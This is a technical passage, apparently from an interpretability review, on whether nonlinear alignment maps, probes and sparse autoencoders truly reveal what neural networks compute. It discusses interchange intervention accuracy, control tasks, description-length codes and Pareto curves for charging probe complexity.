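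A stranger hypothesis is that the network splits the day number into n = 4a + b, where a is 0 or 1 and b runs from 0 to 3, and then computes the answer from a and b. Friday has a = 1 and Tuesday has b = 1, so transplanting a from Friday into Tuesday should give day 5, Saturday, and the answer "Monday". To fit this hypothesis, we send (4, 1) to an activation that produces "Monday" instead. The network hasn't changed, and both hypotheses now have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

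The full proof does this layer by layer for a countable list of inputs. There are always enough activations, because there are only countably many mixed codes but uncountably many activations for each answer. The resulting map is effectively a lookup table, and it works whether the days lie on a ring or in no order. A rotation can't act as a lookup table, because once the researcher has chosen the subspace, the same formula determines the result of every transplantation.

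### Small networks with known answers

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four short vectors, grouped into two pairs, and the network has to decide whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units and was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

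They then compared three kinds of alignment map. The first picked out individual neurons, the second was linear (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and the third was a reversible neural network with ten layers. For the hypothesis that the network computes the two equalities separately and then compares them, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the network has already combined the two equalities by then. With the nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing gives about 50.

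A second task is a better test because Sutter and colleagues controlled which algorithm the network used. Let p, q and r stand for three equalities between pairs of vectors. The correct answer is (p and q) or (q and r), which is the same as q and (p or r). One algorithm stores "p and q" and "q and r", and the other stores "q" and "p or r". The two algorithms always give the same answer on ordinary inputs but can give different answers after a transplantation. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to keep "p and q" and "q and r" in its second layer and another to keep "q" and "p or r" there, then tested both hypotheses on each network.

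| Variables the network was trained to store | Linear map, correct hypothesis | Linear map, wrong hypothesis | Nonlinear map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "p and q", "q and r" | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference between the hypotheses |
| "q", "p or r" | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% for both |

Here the linear maps identified the right algorithm, but the nonlinear maps barely could. This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the hierarchical equality result, because in that case nobody knows for certain what the third layer contains.

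The nonlinear map failed on one hypothesis, the third algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first vector and does everything else in a single step. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for all three kinds of map. The information needed was apparently there, since 1.28 million random inputs all produced different activations, but some of these were very close together. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that didn't. Recovering the first vector would therefore take a very steep map. The reversible network could memorise 1,000 training examples with over 99 per cent accuracy, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55 per cent, even on its training data. The theorem sets no limit on the map's steepness or size, but in practice a map of fixed size can fit many wrong hypotheses,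 though not all of them.

### Untrained language models

The language-model experiments used indirect object identification. A typical prompt describes two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the correct continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or second of the two. Replacing its value with the value from a prompt that repeats the name in the other position should switch the answer to the other name.

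Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints released from throughout training. They used models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and intervened at the middle layer. Only the two larger models learn the task, but with a nonlinear map, untrained models of all four sizes aligned almost perfectly with the algorithm. The two smallest models aligned less well after training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, these models' activations become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

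The theorem doesn't cover untrained models, because they break the fifth assumption. But that assumption concerns ordinary runs, while interchange intervention accuracy measures performance on runs with a transplant. In those runs the inverse map determines the activation, so it can make a network produce answers that the network would never produce in an ordinary run.

For the 410-million-parameter model, the researchers also varied the depth of the map and how long the model had been trained. The model began to get the task right at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map achieved nearly perfect alignment at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. A four-layer map was almost as good but dipped around step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment later in training, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained.

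Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in a curved form, but if they allow any map, they can no longer learn much from a good score. They also have no agreed way to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity.

### Does the map work on new inputs?

If the map is only a lookup table, it should fail on inputs it hasn't seen. In the main language-model experiments, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not. In an appendix experiment where the training and test prompts used different names, none of the maps tried could align the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still aligned perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well, so testing on new names distinguished a model that had learned the task from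 one that hadn't. The paper's discussion section mentions only the failure on unseen names, which makes the result sound worse for nonlinear maps than it is.

But this doesn't show that new inputs would expose a wrong hypothesis about a trained network. In the experiment with p, q and r, the test inputs were freshly drawn random vectors, and the wrong algorithm still scored about as well as the right one. The map probably learned a general rule for computing the wrong algorithm's variables from the information in the activation, rather than memorising anything.

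*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small circuit in which this happens exactly. The task is again to compare two equalities, B₁ for the first pair and B₂ for the second. The circuit computes B₁ but never computes B₂ separately, and it computes the final answer C directly from all four inputs. Since C is true when B₁ and B₂ agree, B₂ is true exactly when B₁ and C agree. We can therefore replace the circuit's variables (B₁, C) with (B₁, B₂) without losing information, and in the new variables the circuit follows the algorithm "compute B₁, compute B₂, compare them". But to change B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed, we have to alter two parts of the real circuit at once.

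Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that loose definitions of computation are trivial, because a free enough choice of mapping lets a physical system count as running almost any program. Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a stronger version of that argument, since it holds even when interventions must have the right effects. They accept that, in a minimal sense, the network implements all these algorithms, because the mapping gives real control over the network's behaviour. But they deny that every such mapping explains the network. A good explanation should predict what happens with new kinds of input, or after further training. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by computing two equalities, the same algorithm should work when arrows replace the faces.

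This standard is sensible, and more demanding than testing on fresh samples of the same kind. But it doesn't determine in advance which maps to allow, and Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to differ between tasks and kinds of system. They are also somewhat reassured by how hard the maps were to find, writing that even reversible neural networks could not learn them. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first vector, but for the other hypotheses, reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps.

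Failing to find a map is weak evidence that none exists. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to the untrained 31-million-parameter Pythia model, the training loss leveled off between 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then suddenly dropped. Anyone who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that no alignment existed. In one of five further training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, they found no alignment even though the model had learned the task, and they suspect that they trained the map badly.

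### Complexity as a measurement

Another reply is to report how complex a map has to be, not just whether one works. In the 410-million-parameter model, the depth needed for near-perfect alignment fell from eight layers at the start of training to one or two later on, and by the end a linear map was almost enough. An untrained network scores just as high under the eight-layer map, so the score at that depth can't be used to measure learning. The required depth is informative because it falls as the model improves at the task.

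Sutter and colleagues found that the linear map's accuracy closely followed the model's own accuracy. This pattern inclined them to think that the model represents the variable linearly, but they could not give a formal reason to count it as evidence. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task, so even a linear map may contribute part of the answer. The depth of a reversible network is also a crude measure of complexity, since it depends on the architecture, the width and how well the training went.

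Restricting the analysis to linear maps avoids most of these problems, but it can hide real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that Róbert Csordás and others trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes a symbol's identity, and its length encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. A linear map can't separate the positions in such a code. Geiger and colleagues knew of no demonstration that a pretrained large language model stores a variable of an algorithm nonlinearly (they count the weekday ring as linear).

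The experiments with p, q and r used a network that was free to choose its own algorithm. The linear map's accuracy for "p and q" and "q and r" rose early in training and then fell in the last two layers, while the nonlinear map's accuracy stayed close to perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network first stored these variables in a simple form and later in a curved one. They may be right, but the nonlinear map also scored well on hypotheses known to be wrong, so its score can't confirm this.

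### Linear in which coordinates?

So far, "linear" has meant linear in the network's own activation space. But invertible maps can make many nonlinear functions linear. For example, squaring isn't linear on the positive numbers, since (x + y)² is not x² + y². If we describe each number by its logarithm, though, squaring becomes multiplication by 2, which is linear, because log x² = 2 log x.

Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, build neural networks on this principle. Their networks have the form

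f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A · g_x(x)),

where g_x and g_y are invertible neural networks and A is a matrix. They define a new kind of addition for inputs, u ⊕ v = g_x⁻¹(g_x(u) + g_x(v)), define scaling in the same way, and do likewise for outputs using g_y. With these operations, f satisfies every requirement for a linear map. In the squaring example, the new "sum" of two numbers is their ordinary product, and squaring preserves it because (xy)² = x²y².

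Berman and colleagues proved that such networks can fit any finite set of training examples to any desired precision. They still can't represent some functions exactly. For example, f can't send exactly three inputs to zero, because those inputs must form a linear subspace in the new coordinates, which contains either one point or infinitely many. If g_x and g_y can be chosen independently, they can also absorb everything about A except its rank, reducing it to a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. We therefore learn very little about a function from knowing that it is linear in this sense.

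The new coordinates can still be useful. Image generators often turn noise into an image over many small steps. Berman and colleagues trained one in which every step is a matrix in the same learned coordinates, so they could multiply the matrices together in advance and generate an image in a single step. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the 100-step version scored 127 and the single-step version scored 131. Because they designed and trained this network to be linear in those coordinates, the result doesn't mean that an existing language model has a hidden linear form.

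These alignment tests rest on the theory of causal abstraction, which gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates to another, so any preference needs a justification from outside the theory. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the fact that if an algorithm is a valid abstraction of a model, it remains one after any invertible change of the model's variables.

For transformers, there is a fairly good reason to prefer ordinary addition to the learned ⊕. Layers read the residual stream linearly and write to it by ordinary addition, while the learned ⊕ generally plays no part in what the network computes. The next layer can therefore use a variable directly if a linear map can isolate it. This argument is weaker for variables that the network uses only several layers later, because the layers in between could decode a curved representation.

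Even linear maps can need further limits, because a linear map can magnify a tiny difference by any amount. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore defines a representation using linear maps to and from the activations, and requires that neither map ever make a vector longer. Under that rule, a variable that shifts the activations by only 0.0003 can't count as clearly represented, even if a linear map without this limit could read it perfectly.

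## How should probes and autoencoders be charged for their parameters?

The theorem on alignment maps implies that a flexible enough map can fit any hypothesis, so a good score means little unless we know how flexible the map was. Researchers who study probes met this problem years earlier. They tested probes on meaningless labels, counted the bits needed to communicate a probe, plotted accuracy against complexity, and restricted the class of predictors. Most of their experiments used the language models ELMo and BERT, which are now long out of date, but the methods apply to any network and, with some changes, to curved descriptions of activations.

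### Control tasks

A probe that predicts a word's part of speech may be reading something the network has worked out about grammar. It may also just recognise the word and recall the tag that usually went with it in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do the second. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags with the same frequencies as the real ones. If "dog" drew the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. The network has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them word by word. The score is

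selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table shows results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

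The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units, which limits the rank to 10, barely lowers accuracy on the real tags and raises selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it made no useful difference here. Training on fewer sentences helped, and so did a penalty on large weights, though only at some settings. Testing on new sentences, the usual check for overfitting, doesn't detect this kind of memorising because the same words appear again.

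Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe with both tasks.

Control tasks work best for properties of single words. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. Control tasks also need a property with many values. Suppose we probed for the weekday ring and gave each day a random angle as the control. The seven weekday averages, in a 4,096-dimensional space, will rarely lie exactly in one plane. If they span six dimensions, a linear map with an offset can send them to any seven angles. The probe's selectivity would then be near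 zero even if the ring were real, unless noise or a weight penalty stopped the probe from using the small differences outside the plane.

Pimentel, Valvoda and others make a related proposal, which replaces the random labels with a control function c applied to the activation R. The score is the information about the property T that is lost by applying c, I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)). According to Belinkov, later work found the two criteria almost equivalent. Belinkov also describes experiments in which Ravichander and others trained models on data where a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. A selective probe can therefore find information that is of no use for the network's task.

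### Description length

A second approach measures the probe's complexity in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations x₁, …, xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a model p that predicts labels from activations, she can send each label in −log₂ p(y | x) bits. That is 1 bit if the model assigns the correct label a probability of 50 per cent, and 0.014 bits if it assigns 99 per cent. The sum over all labels is the ordinary training loss of a classifier. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the total must also account for the probe, and there are three common ways to do this.

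- A two-part code sends the weights θ first and then the labels: L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).
- A variational code sends each weight only as precisely as the predictions require. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, and training produces a distribution β. The length is KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)], where KL measures how far β has moved from α, and E_β is the average over weights drawn from β. A weight that could take almost any value without harming the predictions costs almost nothing.
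- A prequential code, also called an online code, never sends the weights. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, starting from the same random seed, and she uses the result to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The length is t₁ log₂ K plus the loss on each later block under the probe trained on the blocks before it.

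Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied the last two codes to the part-of-speech experiment. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and they did not limit its capacity. Layer 0 of ELMo gives each word the same vector in every context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Prequential code, real / random tags (kilobits) |
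| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe sizes. The probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight of the ten, but the real tags always had the shorter code. Variational training also removes unnecessary units from the probe. At layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

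Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones better than accuracy did. Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices. On a second part-of-speech dataset, this lowered the probe's accuracy on layer 1 only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but it lengthened the prequential code from 192 to 294 kilobits.

The variational and prequential codes mostly agree. But they gave opposite results for layer 2 in a test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code was longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), while the prequential code was shorter (55 against 65 kilobits). A conclusion that rests on a small difference in one code should therefore be checked with the other.

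A prequential code also depends on the learning algorithm. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) therefore adds a term K(T), the length of the shortest program for the learner T, to bound the complexity of the data alone. Within one study, where every probe uses the same optimiser, this term is roughly constant and one can ignore it. Code lengths from studies with different optimisers or block sizes aren't directly comparable.

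### Pareto curves

The variational code has a similar weakness, because its length depends on the prior. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pareto Probing* that a researcher can always choose a prior that favours particular probes. They prefer to keep accuracy and complexity separate. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The researcher trains many probes, plots accuracy against complexity, and draws the frontier through the optimal ones. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, summarises it in one number, but that number depends on the range of complexity plotted.

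They measured the complexity of a linear probe W in two ways. One was its rank, and the other was its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values, ‖W‖* = σ₁ + σ₂ + …. To trace the frontier for the nuclear norm, they minimised

−Σ log p(tᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖*

for many values of λ, where hᵢ is the activation and tᵢ the correct tag. For nonlinear probes they shuffled all the training labels and used the probe's accuracy on those labels as its complexity. Unlike a control task, this gives two occurrences of the same word unrelated labels.

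On part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, BERT did worse than both fastText and a baseline that only identifies the word, at every nuclear norm. It seems absurd that BERT's activations would encode less grammar than the word's identity alone. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this result to the task, because looking up each word's tag in a table already gives 72 to 87 per cent accuracy across five languages. When they switched to parsing whole sentences, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText, and BERT led in every language except Marathi.

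The comparison may also have charged for parameters unevenly. Training adjusted the word vectors in the identity baseline along with the probe, while the other representations stayed fixed. The nuclear norm covered only the probe's matrix, so the baseline was not charged for its large table of trained word vectors. The same mistake is easy to make with curved descriptions, for example by charging for a spline but not for the subspace that contains it.

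A Pareto plot would show reconstruction error or intervention accuracy against complexity, with one frontier for flat descriptions and one for curved descriptions. If the frontiers cross, the better description depends on the complexity budget, and a comparison at one budget would not show that.

### Usable information

Instead of charging for complexity, one can fix a class of predictors in advance and ask how much information that class can extract. Yilun Xu and others formalised this in 2020. Let V be the class, T the property and R the activation. Then

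H_V(T | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(T | R) over all f in V,

and the usable information is I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R), where H_V(T) is the lowest loss for predictors in V that ignore the activation. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose an activation has two entries, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the property is whether they match. The activation determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of the two entries helps to predict it, so a linear (logistic) probe extracts 0 bits. If a later layer stores the product of the entries, a linear probe extracts the full bit. Usable information is therefore a better measure of what computation achieves, because it can increase from one layer to the next, while mutual information can't.

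The weakness of this definition is that it does not penalise flexibility within the class V. If V contains all networks with 1,000 hidden units, it includes the probes that memorised random tags. The definition also assumes that we can find the best member of V, but in practice researchers train on limited data and measure the loss on held-out examples. Voita and Titov show how to recover the missing penalty from a prequential code. They subtract the loss of the probe trained on all the data from the total code length, and the difference measures how many bits it took to learn the probe.

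Choosing V then requires an argument about the network, like the earlier one for preferring linear maps in transformers. If the aim is only to learn whether the activation still contains the information, a larger V makes sense.

### Charging for a whole description

A probe predicts labels, but a description of activations has to reproduce the activations themselves. Its total cost is

total bits = parameters + coordinates + residual.

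The decoder's parameters have to be sent only once, while the coordinates and the residual, the part of the activation that the decoder gets wrong, have to be sent for every activation. A more flexible decoder may reduce the amount sent for the coordinates or the residual, but that saving has to be at least as large as what its extra parameters add.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this idea to sparse autoencoders. If L₀ of the D dictionary features are active and each coefficient takes B bits, the coordinates take at most about L₀(B + log₂ D) bits, because the code must also identify which features are active. For a published GPT-2 dictionary with D = 25,000, L₀ = 65 and B = 7, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

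They also consider an extremely sparse code, with one dictionary entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token, but they multiply the length of the index by B, where their own formula adds the two and gives about 2,006. The code still needs more bits than the ordinary dictionary, though by a much smaller margin than they report, and only because its index is so long. The bigger problem is the size of its dictionary, which would have 50,257¹²⁸ rows.

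The GPT-2 comparison leaves out both the ordinary dictionary and the residual. The dictionary holds 19.2 million numbers. At 16 bits each, a saving of 3,971 bits per token offsets the dictionary's size after about 77,000 tokens, which is very few for this field. The residual matters more, because the dictionary explains only 93 per cent of the variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that comparing it with a lossless code is slightly unfair.

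Description length and sparsity can favour different features. Suppose features A and B each occur in 10 per cent of activations, independently. A dictionary could have one atom for each feature, or three atoms for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-atom dictionary is always sparser (here, 0.19 active atoms on average instead of 0.20), but specifying which atoms are active takes 0.954 bits, compared with 0.938 for the two-atom dictionary. If A and B occur together in 8 per cent of activations, the three-atom dictionary also gives the shorter description, at 0.685 bits. An experiment on handwritten digits compared sparse autoencoders with equal reconstruction error, from very sparse ones whose features looked like whole digits to dense ones whose features were small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description had intermediate sparsity, and its features were pen strokes.

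*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the same measure, the number of bits needed to describe the active features, to test whether an explanation is concise. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that each feature be understandable without knowing the values of the others, and they exclude general nonlinear decoders because these fail that requirement. This objection applies mainly to decoders that combine several coordinates, since a curved decoder with a single coordinate has no interactions between coordinates.

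Fel and colleagues give the most complete accounting, in their comparison of blocks with single directions. For a dictionary of G blocks with k active, the cost per activation is

log₂ C(G, k) + coefficients + residual + dictionary/N,

where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from G, and N is the number of activations that share the dictionary. A coefficient or residual component with variance σ² costs ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits, where δ is the squared error allowed in each direction, or nothing if σ² is below δ. Each free parameter of the dictionary costs ½ log₂ N bits.

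Blocks help mainly by reducing the first term. Choosing 8 of 4,096 four-dimensional blocks takes 81 bits, while choosing 32 of the same 16,384 directions separately takes 330. To decide how much error to allow, Fel and colleagues coarsened activations from the vision model DINOv3 and checked when a fixed linear probe began to perform worse. Image classification and segmentation needed an R² of about 0.8, and depth estimation needed about 0.9.

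Fel and colleagues then trained 288 dictionaries. At the 0.8 level, the design with perpendicular directions in each block gave the shortest descriptions when blocks had two to four dimensions. For a design with fewer constraints, the best size was one to three dimensions. Description length varied little around these sizes, and Fel and colleagues trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size. They could not have used reconstruction error to choose a size, because it fell with every extra dimension, block and active coefficient.

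### When does a curve pay for itself?

Both of these accounts use linear decoders, but the same arithmetic works for curves. Suppose activations with 4,096 entries lie near a curve inside a six-dimensional subspace. A flat description uses six coordinates for each activation. A curved one uses a position along the curve and five corrections, one for each direction perpendicular to it. Both need the same mean and six directions, which take 28,672 numbers, and both leave the same residual outside the subspace, so these terms cancel when we compare the two descriptions.

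Suppose the curve reduces the standard deviation by a factor of eight in five directions. The variance in each falls by a factor of 64, which saves ½ log₂ 64 = 3 bits per direction, or 5 × 3 = 15 bits per activation. A spline with ten knots in the six-dimensional subspace adds 10 × 6 = 60 numbers, or 960 bits at 16 bits each. The bits saved equal the bits added after 960/15 = 64 activations.

An autoencoder with layers of 4,096, 512, 1, 512 and 4,096 units also describes a curve with one coordinate, but it has about 4.2 million weights. If it saves the same 15 bits per activation and replaces the 28,672 numbers for the subspace, it breaks even after about 4.4 million activations. If the residual code still needs the subspace, it breaks even after about 4.5 million.

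| Curved description | Extra numbers | Break-even if it saves 15 bits | Break-even if it saves 5 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spline, ten knots in 6 dimensions | 60 | 64 | 192 |
| Spline, seven knots in 64 dimensions | 448 | 478 | 1,434 |
| Autoencoder, decoder only | 2.1 million | 2.2 million | 6.6 million |
| Autoencoder, both halves | 4.2 million | 4.4 million | 13.3 million |

The second row is close to what Wurgaft and colleagues did for the weekdays. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, then fitted a spline through the seven averages. Fitting the spline in the full space would have taken 64 times as many numbers.

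Bob needs only the decoder to reconstruct activations, so a strict description length would use the third row. But an interface has to read new activations as well as write them, and I(T; R) and the other measures for probes concern reading. Much of the unwanted flexibility can also be in the encoder, where counting only the decoder's parameters would miss it. When comparing interfaces, it is therefore safer to count the parameters of both.

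The 15-bit saving assumes that recording the position along the curve takes no more bits than recording the flat coordinate it replaces. But a twisting curve is longer than its extent in any one direction, so recording the position to the same accuracy takes more bits. If it takes three more, the saving falls to 12 bits and the ten-knot spline breaks even after 80 activations instead of 64. A smaller reduction in spread has a larger effect on the break-even point. If the curve only halves the spread in each direction, the saving is 5 bits and the spline needs 192 activations.

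Studies often use 100 million activations or more, but only those near this particular curve count towards the 4.4 million. If one token in a thousand names a weekday, an autoencoder for the weekday ring would need 4.4 billion tokens of text to make up for its parameters, while the ten-knot spline would need 64,000.

### Why parameter counts overcharge large networks

Counting 16 bits for every weight assumes that Bob needs to know each one separately and precisely. In a large network, most weights can change a little without affecting the output, and many different settings compute the same function. The training data determine far less information than the full list of weights contains.

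*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) showed how much we can overcount the bits needed to describe a model's parameters. It compared codes for the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, which fall into ten classes.

| Code | Length, including the model (kilobits) |
| --- | --- |
| No model | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | more than 428,000 |
| Two-part, after compressing the network | more than 14,000 |
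| Variational | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 45.3 |

Under the first two-part code, describing the labels with the network takes more than 2,500 times as much code as sending them directly. Yet networks of this kind classified about 93 per cent of new images correctly, so they must have found regularities. The prequential code takes this into account. Its length grows only when the probe or network makes wrong predictions while it is still learning, so a weight that doesn't slow down learning adds nothing to the length.

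Memorised information still counts towards the code length. Blier and Ollivier also trained a network on images of digits with random labels. Ordinary training can memorise such labels, but under the variational code the code length settled at that of having no model, with no information in the weights. A prequential code gives a similar result for random labels, because learning earlier ones doesn't help to predict the next.

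To redo the autoencoder example on this basis, we train the autoencoder and a flat description on the same growing set of activations and add up the bits each needs for the next block. Suppose, for illustration, that the autoencoder needs 20 more bits per activation than the flat description for the first 10,000 activations and 15 fewer after that. It falls 200,000 bits behind and recovers them over the next 13,333 activations, so it breaks even after about 23,000 activations instead of 4.4 million. The real break-even point could be lower with a smooth curve and a well-chosen optimiser, or much higher with noisy data. Unlike a parameter count, it can't be calculated in advance and has to be measured.

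A prequential code leaves out parameters that were set before training starts. The decoder from the third section that contains a copy of the network's early layers has nothing to learn, so it would do well from the first block, and its millions of copied weights would add nothing to the code length. Those weights belong to the learner T, so only the term K(T) covers them, as it does for any component trained beforehand on other data. A fair comparison has to train every method from scratch or include the description length of any copied or pretrained weights.

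A penalty measured in bits also would not expose every false alignment. It should catch lookup tables, but it might miss a map that has learned a general rule for the wrong algorithm, as one of Sutter and colleagues' maps probably did, because such a map can predict new cases using few bits.

### What to match

A comparison needs more than equal parameter counts. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, who use a prequential code to compare kinds of interface, matched rank, sparsity, trainable parameters, optimisation effort and the number of updates wherever the designs allowed. For flat and curved descriptions, the list should be somewhat longer:

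- Rank. Both sides should get the same number of coordinates, under the same convention for whether a circle needs one or two. If the curve lies inside a six-dimensional subspace, the flat side should also be tested with all six.
- Parameters. These include the subspace, the mean, any stored examples and any learned word vectors, ideally converted to bits with the same code.
- Training data. Both sides should see the same activations and get the same chance to converge. Because small samples hurt flexible maps more, it helps to report results at several sample sizes.
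- Tuning effort. Suppose scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, purely by chance. The best of 100 settings will then beat the best of five by about 0.27 points on average, which is more than the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes in Hewitt and Liang's experiment. Researchers should try equally many settings on both sides and choose between them on data that they don't use for the final score.
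- Supervision. A fair rival for a spline through labelled averages is PCA on the same averages, or a linear regression on the same labels. Methods that train on the outcomes of interventions need a flat rival trained on those outcomes too.
- An offset. The linear side needs its 4,096 extra numbers for the mean. A later section gives the measured effect of leaving them out.

These budgets can conflict. Each additional flat direction takes 4,096 parameters, so the 60 parameters of a spline are too few to add even one direction to the flat model. The autoencoder's 4.2 million parameters would be enough for about 1,000 more directions, which could reconstruct almost anything near the curve but would be useless as a short list of coordinates. It is therefore better to run the comparison twice, once with equal coordinates and once with equal bits, and report both results.

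## What do transplantation and locality tests show?

A description can encode activations in few bits and still play no part in what the network computes. Transplantation tests whether it plays a part by changing the coordinates and checking the network's output. The result depends on how the researcher decodes the changed coordinates into activations and on what else the swap alters. Flat and curved descriptions differ in both respects.

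### The procedure

The steps below use the earlier weekday example, with Monday in the base prompt and Thursday in the donor prompt. The hypothesis is that the network stores the starting day and then adds two.

1. Run the hypothesised algorithm on the base, but with the donor's starting day. It predicts "Saturday".
2. Run the network on the donor and save the activation x_donor at the chosen layer and token.
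3. Run the network on the base up to the same point, which gives x_base, and encode both activations as z_donor = E(x_donor) and z_base = E(x_base).
4. Build z_new by taking the chosen coordinates from z_donor and the rest from z_base.
5. Decode z_new into an activation x_new, put it in place of x_base, and let the network continue.
6. Compare the network's answer with the prediction.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the hypothesis's prediction. Researchers usually keep only prompts that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap is evidence against the hypothesis and can't be explained by the network not knowing the answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that also fixes the donor for each base, so every method is tested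 on the same pairs. For indirect object identification, its private test set uses names that don't occur in the public data. This matters for flexible maps because Sutter and colleagues needed unseen names to tell trained models from untrained ones in their experiments.

An intermediate accuracy is hard to interpret. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(a and b) or c", where each of the three is true half the time. At one position in layer 7, a learned subspace for the final answer reached about 78 per cent accuracy. The subspace seems to carry only c. Swaps between two inputs succeed when "a and b" is false in both, because the answer then depends only on c.

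If a, b and c are independent, a subspace that carried only c would score about 81 per cent. A swap would fail only when c is false in the donor (probability 1/2) and the two inputs differ on "a and b" (probability 3/8), which happens about 19 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues look for such patterns by linking every pair of inputs that can be swapped successfully in both directions, then searching for large groups in which nearly all pairs are linked.

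### Formulas for three kinds of interface

For a flat subspace, the formula is the same as in distributed alignment search, with the subspace's directions as the columns of Q:

x_new = x_base + QQᵀ(x_donor − x_base).

If the encoder first subtracts an offset b, it subtracts b from both activations, so b cancels in a transplant. A subspace through the origin is therefore at no disadvantage in this test, but it is at a disadvantage when researchers set coordinates to chosen values.

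For an invertible nonlinear map A, the formula is

x_new = A⁻¹(A(x_base) + S[A(x_donor) − A(x_base)]),

where S is a diagonal matrix with ones for the chosen coordinates and zeros for the rest. If A is a rotation, this reduces to the first formula. If A is curved, the change can depend on the base. Moving three days forward around the weekday ring, for example, means moving in a different direction from each starting day.

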